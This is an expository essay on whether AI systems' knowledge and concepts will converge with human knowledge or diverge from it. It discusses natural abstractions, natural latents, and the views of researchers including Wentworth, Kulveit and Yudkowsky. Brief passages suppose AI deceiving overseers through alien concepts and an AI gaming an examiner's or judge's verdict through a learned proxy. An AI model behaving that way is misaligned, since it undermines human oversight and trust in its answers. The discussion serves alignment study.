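# Will an AI's knowledge stay close to human knowledge or go far beyond it as training proceeds?

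## What it means for AI and human knowledge to overlap

Researchers disagree about how closely the knowledge an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires will match human knowledge as training proceeds. Two imagined medical systems illustrate the disagreement. The first knows what the best physicians know. It recognises the same diseases and reasons from the same causes, and a good physician could follow each step. The second predicts illness better than any physician, using regularities in the data that medicine has no names for, and no physician could state most of what it knows. Some forecasters expect advanced AI to resemble the first system, with a picture of the world built mostly from concepts people already have. Others expect it to know far more than people do, perhaps in concepts people do not use.

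Whether AI knowledge stays close to human knowledge affects what to expect from AI in science. A system that stays within human knowledge can still speed up research by applying any specialist's knowledge to any problem, but its discoveries would mostly be ones that people could have reached with more time. A system that goes well beyond human knowledge might produce findings that no research programme was heading towards. The question matters equally for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger about a leading interpretability researcher, reports Olah's guess that the concepts inside models become clearer and more human as models improve, then stay clear but become alien past roughly human-level performance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most mental work.)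 Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, compares the difficulty of explaining such concepts to humans with that of a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500, and adds that alien concepts would make it easier for a system to mislead its overseers.

### How a network acquires knowledge

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, the first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of human text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable, repeating this an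 enormous number of times. Because text is about the world, weights that carry information about the world tend to predict text better, so training can put facts into the network without anyone writing them in.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recount a well-known case. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found inside it a single unit whose activity predicted the sentiment of a review as well as the best methods of the day. The training task was only to guess characters. Presumably the unit arose because pleased and displeased customers go on to write different things. (A later paper questioned how far the network's predictions depend on that unit; Li and colleagues call its results unclear.)

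Developers can apply the same prediction method to measurements of nature, such as planetary positions or protein sequences, so that the network learns about the world directly rather than through what people have written.

In reinforcement learning, the network makes an attempt, such as a proof, a program or a move in a game, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Since the network has no worked example to copy, nothing in the reward itself favours the method a person would use. However, language models already have human habits of writing and reasoning by this stage. They learn these from pretraining and usually also from supervised fine-tuning, an intermediate step in which they learn to imitate example answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to "reasoning systems", which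 use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train these systems largely by reinforcement learning.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system learns a game by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. People may give it only the rules of the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could later decode many human chess concepts from its network.

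Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, during any of these processes. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one shows what the training between them added.

### Representations, concepts, world-models and ontologies

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers. That list is the network's representation of the input, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

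A concept is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps its holder solve a task. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) give the example of a beak in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Someone who understands the concept can recognize beaks on birds they have never seen before. Under their definition, a concept must contain useful information and be minimal, meaning that it leaves out irrelevant detail. They look for concepts inside a network as directions in the space of representations. They admit that it is a strong assumption that concepts take this form, but it has a good deal of support from probes, which are simple models that researchers train to detect a chosen concept in a network's representations.

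A world-model is whatever inside a system lets it predict how things are and what will happen. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) complains that the term has no precise definition, and usage does vary. The survey *World Models* (2026) asks for a model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. Li and colleagues ask for less, only that the network represent the current state of the world, but they make the requirement exact. Let w be a state of the world, α the process of observing it, and f₁ the part of the network's computation that turns the observation into a representation. The network contains a world-model if some simple function g recovers a simplified description φ(w) of the world from that representation:

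g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, w is the living room, α is the camera, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan. Both g and φ must be simple, because otherwise every network would meet the definition. Li and colleagues count the world-model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute φ(w) directly from the raw input.

Under this definition, good performance does not establish a world-model, since a long enough lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing anything one would call a model of the game. Where the world has no exact mathematical form, one option Li and colleagues offer is to let φ be any description a person can understand. A test built this way can only find the parts of a world-model that people can describe.

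An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Del Rivo's examples include atoms, classical physics, and everyday objects such as tables and people, and he points out that an agent, like a person, may use several ontologies at once. An AI could go beyond human knowledge by holding many more facts in a human ontology, or by describing the world in concepts that no human ontology contains.

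### The notation

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew machine and human knowledge as two overlapping circles for a 2022 talk, *Beyond interpretability*. M is what machines know and H is what humans know, so M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only machines know. This notation is still used. The usual example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

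H−M (what humans know and the model doesn't) and M−H (the reverse) can both be large. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to make odd errors even where they excel. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report, general-purpose models that can handle complex material still failed at simple tasks such as counting objects.

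What counts as part of M depends partly on convention. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two superhuman knowledge, so a new inference from known facts counts towards M−H.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues make a more serious assumption in the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, where they treat a network's representational space and its knowledge as interchangeable. Philosophers of mind would object, because they distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the list of numbers, from its content, which is what the numbers stand for. This distinction is also recommended to interpretability researchers in the post *what the hell is a representation anyway*. Two networks can carry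 the same content in quite different numbers, and a network can carry information that a probe detects but that plays no part in its output. So a difference between representations is evidence of a difference in knowledge, but it is not the same thing.

Even concepts that seem to belong to M∩H may not. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that concepts humans and machines appear to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. They suggest writing the machine's concept of sentiment as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it only partly matches the human one.

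### Two measures of overlap

"Overlap" can mean either of two ratios. Coverage is the share of human knowledge that the AI also has, |M∩H| / |H|. The shared fraction is the share of the AI's knowledge that humans also have, |M∩H| / |M|. Here M is the set of things the AI knows, H is the set of things humans know, and the bars mean the number of items in a set.

The figures below are invented. They suppose that human knowledge consists of 1,000 items and compare two checkpoints of one system.

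| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI knows (M) | 400 | 5,000 |
| Shared items (M∩H) | 380 | 950 |
| AI-only items (M−H) | 20 | 4,050 |
| Human-only items (H−M) | 620 | 50 |
| Coverage | 38% | 95% |
| Shared fraction | 95% | 19% |

Between the two checkpoints, coverage rises from 38% to 95%, while the shared fraction falls from 95% to 19%. Someone who tracks only coverage will correctly report that the AI is converging on human knowledge, and someone who tracks only the shared fraction will correctly report that it is leaving human knowledge behind.

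Hewitt and colleagues describe a dispute roughly like this one. People who hold the view they call "automatic convergence" point to the rapid growth of M∩H, from models that could barely write a paragraph to models that write poetry and code, and infer that the remaining gap between machine and human understanding will close. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman machines will probably widen it. But the growth of M∩H is growth in coverage, which doesn't show how large M−H is. The disagreement is still partly real, since the convergence view implies that the AI-only region will shrink away too, and the late checkpoint in the table would refute that.

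The shared fraction can never exceed |H| / |M|, because shared items cannot outnumber human items. If an AI has 5,000 items of knowledge and humans have 1,000, the fraction is at most 20%, even if the AI learns everything people know. The shared fraction therefore depends heavily on whether M grows much larger than H, and only secondarily on how well the AI learns what people know.

Nobody can make such a count for a real system, because knowledge does not come in standard units. Any chemistry model will have a huge M−H, made of trivia, if each measured property of each molecule is an item, but it may have almost none if only general concepts count. This is why much of the argument is about concepts rather than facts.

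### Whose knowledge counts as human

H is ambiguous too, and a claim that an AI has gone "beyond human knowledge" can change from true to false with the reading.

H could mean what one person knows. A language model that has absorbed textbooks on law, botany and Icelandic grammar would then know far more than H includes, even if it had nothing new to tell a specialist. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that an individual can learn only a small subset of domains, and that people cannot combine their abilities in a single mind, as an AI could at least in theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, likewise distinguishes matching an ordinary human baseline from matching the combined intellectual capability of humanity.

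H might instead be what the best experts know. This is a natural choice for chess because, as Schut and colleagues note, people have studied the game long enough to give a well-scoped estimate of H. Or H might be everything people have written down, which includes old papers that no living expert remembers but excludes skills that nobody has put into words, such as a potter's feel for clay. The broadest definition is everything people could learn. Under this definition, a chess idea that a machine finds and a grandmaster then masters was always part of H, which isn't true under the narrower ones.

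The most useful default is to count knowledge as AI-only if no human has it, expert or not. Human knowledge (H) then grows over time, and an item leaves the AI-only set (M−H) when someone learns it.

### Four grades of AI-only knowledge

The items in M−H differ in how far they lie from human understanding, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

1. New combinations of human concepts. A chess program might join familiar manoeuvres in a position where strong players would not think to use them together.
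2. New concepts that people can learn. Hewitt and colleagues want to coin words for such concepts, and they stress that a useful new word has to name something within a learner's reach, given some help.
3. Results that people can check but not grasp. A computer can verify every line of a long proof, or a trial can confirm that a drug works, while nobody can explain why the result holds.
4. Knowledge that cannot be put in human terms at all, whatever the teacher or the time allowed.

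The line between the two lowest grades is blurred. Schut and colleagues concede that a new chess concept may be closely related to several known, more general ones, and that any description of it in words will resemble existing ideas because those words are already used for them. Knowledge can also move between grades. A proof that people can currently check but not learn from may yield a teachable concept once somebody finds the right way to present it. Del Rivo's physicist in the year 500 would have grade 2 knowledge, though teaching it would take a very long time.

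Grade 4 is the hardest to establish. *Human ≠ AGI* asserts that there are domains in which people could not meaningfully take part, and Hewitt and colleagues think people will never be able to reason over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. But Hewitt and colleagues also allow that any concept may be describable in existing words, if only at cumbersome length. If so, grade 4 contains only what would take too long to explain, and where it begins depends on how much time we assume the learner will spend. A failed attempt to teach a concept does not show that it belongs in grade 4, because a better teacher might have succeeded. Placing a concept there requires an argument about the limits of human minds as well as evidence about the machine.

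## Reasons to expect the overlap to stay large

There are two arguments for expecting AI knowledge to stay close to human knowledge. The first is that the world has a structure that any good learner will find, so people and machines arrive at the same concepts independently. The second is that a model that learns from human text mostly reorganises what people have already written.

The first argument, that AIs converge on human concepts, would apply even to a system that had never seen human text. The second, that models reorganise human text, gives no reason to expect such a system to resemble people. The second also implies a tighter limit on knowledge, because a model that only reorganises human text cannot get far beyond what the text contains. An AI that converged on human concepts could still know vastly more facts than people do.

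### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the convergence argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to things far away from that part and drops the rest. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but someone across the room who wants to know whether the air will melt an ice cube needs little more than its temperature.

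The forum post *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability: the information that matters far away from a system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds will come to use them.

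Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, the world might abstract well, and AI systems might all learn the same summaries of it, but human concepts might be peculiar to primates. AI systems' concepts would then resemble each other but not ours.

The second claim has a weaker and a stronger version. In a summary of a talk, Wentworth says that most human concepts are natural abstractions. LessWrong's reference page *Natural Abstraction* makes the stronger claim that natural abstractions are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. If most human concepts are natural and an AI acquires the natural ones, coverage will be high. Only the stronger version also implies a high shared fraction, because under it people already have every natural abstraction an AI could find. That version is hard to believe as a claim about human history, since entropy is as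 good a candidate for a natural abstraction as any and people lacked the concept until the nineteenth century.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

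Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means the two parts are independent once one knows Λ, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them. Redundancy means one can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn about the second batch from the first. If they see about 700 heads in the first, they should expect about 700 in the second. Once they know the bias is 0.7, they can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. The bias also approximately satisfies redundancy, because either batch is enough to estimate it closely. The fraction of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or about 0.0145, so it falls within 0.03 of the bias about 96% of the time.

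Other facts about the coin fail one condition or the other. The result of the 412th flip is not redundant, because it can't be worked out from the second batch. The fact that the coin favours heads is redundant, because either batch is enough to show it, but it doesn't mediate between the batches. Someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can still learn from the first batch whether to expect 550 or 700 heads in the second.

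Temperature plays the same role in a gas. Any moderately large chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent given that temperature.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short of them and show that their results survive small errors. In their worked example, the bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and the question is which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch is left with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Their theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias is left with at most about 0.12 bits.

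### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents divide the observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, make the same predictions about them, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent doesn't have to meet any other condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle calculate hers.

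Bob's latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain any information they share. Either part alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, so her latent consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must contain it.

In the coin example, Bob might never think of a bias and might simply memorise the first batch, flip by flip. His memory is a valid mediator, because someone who already knows the first batch completely can learn nothing more about it from the second. But he could still recover Alice's 0.7 by counting the heads. Bob could also use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent is recoverable from each of them. This is the redundancy condition, so the guarantee holds only for natural latents.

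If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem implies that the AI's information includes Alice's natural concepts, which supports high coverage. But the theorem doesn't limit what else the AI's latent contains. Bob's memorised batch, for example, includes a thousand details that Alice lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't support a high shared fraction unless both agents use natural latents, in which case each agent's variable is a function of the other's.

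"A function of" is also a weak relation, because the theorem allows the function to be arbitrarily complicated. A concept that takes an enormous calculation to extract would satisfy the theorem, but it would fail Li and colleagues' test for a world-model, which allows only a simple function. An interpretability researcher would probably never find such a concept.

The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions. Superhuman AI is interesting largely because it would predict better than people, and the theorem does not apply where its predictions are better. The theorem still covers the parts of the world that people already predict well, since it allows the agents to disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with a change of scientific theory. General relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity where Newton's predictions were right, and a scientist who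 works with natural latents can be confident that they will carry over to the next theory. By analogy, an AI with a much larger ontology would keep the concept of "temperature" and perhaps that of "tree".

None of this shows that human concepts are natural latents, and some systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts obey a fixed constraint and are independent given its value. Two single flips of the coin do not meet this condition, because the bias connects them but one flip reveals very little about the bias.

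The theorem also states what translation requires without showing that training produces it. Wentworth and Lorell say convergence was not the paper's main focus and offer only an intuition for it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a predictor with limited capacity will tend to store it. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a system that has to reason reliably when any single input may fail will tend to track it. This is plausible but unproven. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, had already pointed out gaps between the programme's theorems and its claims. The newer theorems tolerate approximation, but the argument that systems will learn translatable variables is still informal.

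Wentworth and Lorell cite language learning as evidence that convergence happens in practice. They argue that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely referents before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret, and that different networks seem to develop similar representations. The argument about babies is weak evidence about machines, because babies and the adults who teach them have the same kind of brain and the same senses.

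### Is the similarity in the world or in the learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) turns that worry into a general objection. Harwood argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. He gives examples in which changing only one factor removes the shared concept. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue. Similarly, a person on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop.

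His most useful example is a small game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. A program moves a cursor around and can flip the pixel beneath it. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each pixel and play perfectly without any abstraction. If training penalises long programs, the result will probably be a short one that treats "top half" and "bottom half" as units. If the scoring instead rewards a white rim and a black central square, the same system under the same penalty will develop "rim" and "centre" as its units.

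So convergence seems to require similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks that with all those conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

In the main reply to his post, a commenter accepts the condition about environments and rejects the rest. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Goals and constraints can also differ, provided they push the system towards general-purpose ability and it gets there. A specialised agent will use only some of the natural abstractions, but a fully general one needs nearly all of them. A capable system could in principle do without them, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but this might take exponentially more computing power. The commenter adds that a lack of convergence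 among general, capable systems with different goals and constraints would refute the hypothesis.

The requirement of generality excludes the pixel game, because neither program in it is at all general. Another commenter shows how easily a richer environment changes the result. If both programs play on one board, each benefits from learning the other's concepts, because they help it predict the other's moves. However, the requirement of generality makes the hypothesis hard to test on existing systems, because a defender can always say that a system whose concepts diverged wasn't general enough. Harwood reports that Alex Altair, a fellow researcher, suggested a way to make the hypothesis more testable, which is to measure how much a system's abstractions change as its goals change. A set of abstractions would count as natural if small changes in goals hardly altered it and only enormous ones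 replaced it.

If infrared light was a natural abstraction before anyone knew of it, then natural abstractions can lie outside human knowledge until greater ability makes them discoverable. A more capable machine should then find some that people have not. Although the reply does not mention it, the best defence of convergence therefore also implies a growing set of concepts that only AIs have, though people could presumably learn them.

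### Trees and betrayal

Many people think some concepts are natural and others are not. A commenter on Harwood's post gives distance as an example of a natural concept and the metre as one that isn't. Other cultures have measured in cubits and yards, and if cultural evolution ran again the units would differ, but people would still have a concept of distance and still think trees are taller than grass. The commenter also notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky appears to reject the hypothesis in one place and partly endorse it in another.

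In 2020, Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarised four conversations with researchers who were optimistic about AI safety. It included a guess that AI systems would become more interpretable as they started to use human concepts, which is close to the first half of Olah's curve. A commenter objected that this treats abstractions as points on a single line from crude to refined, so that a machine has to pass through the human ones as it improves. If the space of abstractions has many dimensions, a machine could reach concepts that are just as useful as ours but nothing like them.

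One argument is that the world largely determines which abstractions are useful. "Tree" is a recurring pattern on Earth, and aliens who paid attention would notice it too. They could also notice the patterns in human behaviour that people call anger and sadness, even without human-like minds. One objection is that this holds for "tree" but not for "betrayal", which depends on how human minds work. On that view, an AI may well share people's low-level concepts but lack their high-level ones, and most of what people value is high-level.

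The reply was that early AI systems will have to deal with people, so they will need a concept of betrayal to predict what people will do. A system that never deals with people might never form that concept, just as a system that never deals with Earth might never form the concept of a tree.

This reply is persuasive that an AI would have some concept of betrayal, but less persuasive that the concept would match the human one. The sceptical side of the exchange gave the example of a concept of "bird" that excludes ostriches and includes the platypus. That concept would be nearly as useful as ours for most purposes, and an AI's concept of "betrayal" might similarly differ from the human one in hard cases.

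The participants also disagreed about what image classifiers show. By then networks had roughly matched human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but made mistakes that people would not. One side argued that the networks' simple features, such as edge, curve and colour detectors, are recognisably human, and that their high-level features are strange because ImageNet is narrow enough for a system to do well with bad concepts. The sceptical side proposed a test. If these concepts are merely immature, they should resemble those of small children, who are also short of data. If they differ from children's concepts without being uniformly worse, there is more than one good way to divide the world into concepts.

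### Convergence that can break

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (Kulveit, 2026) also uses image classifiers as its main case study, and defends a weaker claim than Wentworth's. Kulveit draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to move fast through water without wasting energy. However, that shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid and octopuses, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks or dolphins. Kulveit likewise expects learners under similar pressures in similar environments to converge on similar abstractions, but a change in architecture, training pressure or optimisation method may undo the convergence.

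According to Kulveit, the strongest pressure is to save memory and computation. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, while describing it as an object takes only a few, such as its position and momentum. Every physical system that computes has to economise, so he expects concepts as basic as "object" and "number" to appear almost everywhere.

An ordinary image classifier largely agrees with people on natural photographs. But someone who searches for a tiny change that will fool it can make it confidently label an image a toaster when a person still sees an apple and some faint noise. Kulveit describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the answer to stay the same across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people.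 One search turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes.

Both kinds of classifier learned from the same source, images on the internet. A constraint that the designers chose determined whether the classifiers' concepts matched human ones closely or only superficially. This supports Harwood on the importance of the learner, but a fairly simple constraint was enough to bring the concepts much nearer to ours, which would be surprising if there were as many equally good concepts as the 2020 objection supposed.

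Kulveit regards natural latents as one important source of convergence, in cases where the world itself provides a stable summary. He denies that convergence among similar learners shows that an abstraction is a feature of the world. A commenter sympathetic to natural abstractions replies that the pressures to predict well and use few resources are close to universal. If that is right, "similarly pressured learners" includes almost every capable mind, and the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. Evidence from the classifiers suggests that the reply isn't quite right for present systems, which faced both pressures and still needed an extra constraint.

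Commenters also disagree about whether a concept can be natural without a prior choice of how to describe things. Colours that are close together when measured by red, green and blue content can be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness, so whether they form a cluster depends on the measurements. A defender replies that natural abstraction research relies on information theory, which does not depend on such choices. This is partly correct, because re-describing X₁ and X₂ separately, without losing information, changes neither mediation nor redundancy. But the conditions do depend on how one divides the world into X₁ and X₂, and the theorem assumes that the agents already agree on that division.

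Human text gives AI systems another environment in common with humans, and Kulveit expects systems that learn from it to pick up concepts as human as money, smiles and promises. Reinforcement learning later in training puts different pressure on those concepts. He worries that the concept of goodness in a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could agree with the human one in a very large number of cases but diverge from it under strong optimisation, as "apple" did in the classifiers. If so, agreement on ordinary examples does not establish that a concept belongs to M∩H, and an overlap measured at one checkpoint may not last until the next.

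### Models as cultural technology

The argument from limitation starts from the point that when a network trained on human text contains human concepts, the text is an obvious explanation, and natural abstractions are not needed to account for them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that people should not think of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, libraries and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses many facts about production and demand into a single figure, and a language model compresses a body of text, with detail lost in both cases.

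Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the article, explains the technical basis in a commentary, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Pretraining fits a model by maximum likelihood, and Shalizi points out that this method uses a proper score, meaning that a model gets the best possible average score by giving each continuation a probability equal to the frequency with which people write it. Ideal pretraining would therefore produce a perfect copy of the distribution of human writing, including its mistakes, and a prompt would select part of that distribution.

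Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, for whom intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols and habits. The alphabet is an example of intellect, because millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, and so provide stored intellect rather than creative intelligence.

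On this view, a model should cover a very large share of written knowledge. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. They also deny that scaling, meaning more data and computing power for current designs, will turn models into intelligent agents. Most of what a model appears to add should then be new combinations of things people have written, which is the first of the four grades of AI-only knowledge. A model should also perform worse the further a problem is from anything in the literature.

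But the view allows for some AI-only knowledge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human" and unexpected connections between fields. If a model picks up a regularity spread across ten thousand documents that no reader has noticed, that knowledge is AI-only, even though people produced the information. Farrell and Shalizi restate the position in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), but concede that some of the abstractions a model uses internally "may be orthogonal to any human concept." A model can apparently reproduce human writing by non-human means, so even if it imitated that writing perfectly, we still wouldn't know how far its concepts overlap with human ones.

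The argument's weakest point is that it depends on the training target, since a copy of human writing is the ideal result only while the developer rewards copying. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that a developer can deliberately train a model towards a different distribution, that reinforcement learning from human feedback already does so to some extent, and that the possibilities seem huge to him. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers and the ratings serve as the reward. Farrell and colleagues reasonably count these ratings as another form of human input.

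It is harder to say the same of a reward that comes from a program's tests or from software that checks proofs. People wrote the checker, but it will accept a correct proof that no person would have thought of. Farrell and Shalizi partly answer this objection by arguing that language models tend to become less coherent the longer they reason, and that scaling does not readily fix this. If they are right, this would limit how far a model can get beyond its training text in practice, but it would not restore the original argument that the goal of training is human text itself.

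The view applies only to some systems. Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on language models and set aside scientific uses of AI such as protein folding, where the training data are largely measurements. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day build and revise its own models of the world as people do, though in 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from doing so.

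If a language model correctly proved an open problem by a method that specialists did not recognise, that would be strong evidence against the view as it applies to language models. Defenders of the view could still call the method a recombination of existing ideas. But nearly every human proof also recombines existing ideas, so this reply would save the view only by counting most of what people call discovery as recombination.

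## Reasons to expect AI knowledge to go far beyond ours

Both arguments for a large overlap allow that an AI could have some knowledge that people lack, and other researchers expect that part to grow much larger than the shared part. A good reason to expect an AI to know more than people often isn't a reason to expect it to use stranger concepts, so it helps to ask which of these two claims each argument supports.

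### Thoughts built from other concepts

Yudkowsky made the most extreme claim about concepts in his 2022 *List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he wrote that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and that it is alien "on a staggering scale". He applied this even to GPT-3, a language model trained on human text, and thought that someone who could interpret the numbers inside it would probably still find nothing that translates well into human thinking. He gave no argument for this in item 33.

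In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would reproduce Yudkowsky's. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction, "at least in the places which matter", and that most of their other disagreements follow from this. Wentworth puts about 10–20% weight on Yudkowsky being right about natural abstraction.

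Some people who replied to Wentworth read Yudkowsky differently. One thinks Yudkowsky accepts that concepts such as "temperature" are natural, and worries about concepts that are natural only to minds built like ours, such as awe or laughter. Another, who had worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, remembers him as the more optimistic of the two about matching an AI's concepts to human ones. Yudkowsky's reason was that an idea like "carbon atoms in diamond" stays stable as a mind learns more.

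Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is much milder than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match with human concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the worst match for concepts that depend on the AI's own workings. His example is "easy to understand". A person judges ease partly by effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He allows that the human concept may still be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI. Martin Randall, another commenter, compared the two statements and could not tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

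The milder version is more useful because it predicts where the overlap between human and AI concepts should fail. An AI should share our concepts of "apple" and "gluon" but not "appealing". The usual reply, as with betrayal, is that an AI has to model human minds to predict people. Lucius Bushnaq compares this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a mathematics problem, which is easier if you know the right answer. In the same way, an AI predicting people's fumbling attempts to say what they value would benefit from a clear version of what they are trying to say. This is a good reason to expect the AI to know about human values, but it might use that knowledge only in its model of people and not when thinking about anything else.

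The commenter David Jilk points out a problem with the extreme version, in which an AI's concepts have nothing in common with ours. Such an AI could not read our books. It would have to rediscover electrons by experiment, and experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. So an AI that quickly became powerful by absorbing human science would need some access to human concepts.

### An AI that models people as quantum fields

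Much of the discussion under Wentworth's post concerns an imaginary AI that models the world directly in terms of quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. A person appears in its world-model as an enormous pattern in those fields. The AI can predict what the person will do and say, but nothing in its reasoning corresponds to "person", "company" or "promise". Wentworth uses the example to show that an AI could be highly capable, including at dealing with people, without using a human ontology. Expressing an instruction in the AI's own terms would require specifying it at the level of fields.

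The commenter ozziegooen objects that such an AI could still talk to us about companies and promises. It could switch to human concepts when a question required them, just as a physicist who knows relativity can solve a school mechanics problem without using relativity.

Wentworth, who says he is playing devil's advocate, replies that it would not need to switch. It could calculate what would happen after each sound its loudspeaker might make, and make the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could calculate which answer would get a mark from the examiner, without considering what the question means.

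But ozziegooen asks what the AI would then be missing. If someone asks whether a certain arrangement counts as a "company", the AI can predict what people would say and give that answer. It would pass any test of understanding we could set.

Another commenter answers that the difference appears when there is no judge whose verdict the AI can predict. While a human judge is in the room, the physics of the room determines whether the judge would accept something. Once the judge has left, the AI has to rely on whatever proxy it learned, perhaps a pattern of sound waves that matched the judge's verdicts only while the judge was speaking. Ebenezer Dukakis doubts that this has much to do with alien concepts. He argues that an AI trained to predict books would constantly practise extracting a philosopher's opinions from its simulation of the philosopher. If it later failed on new cases, that would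 be a failure to generalise, which can also happen to a system with ordinary concepts.

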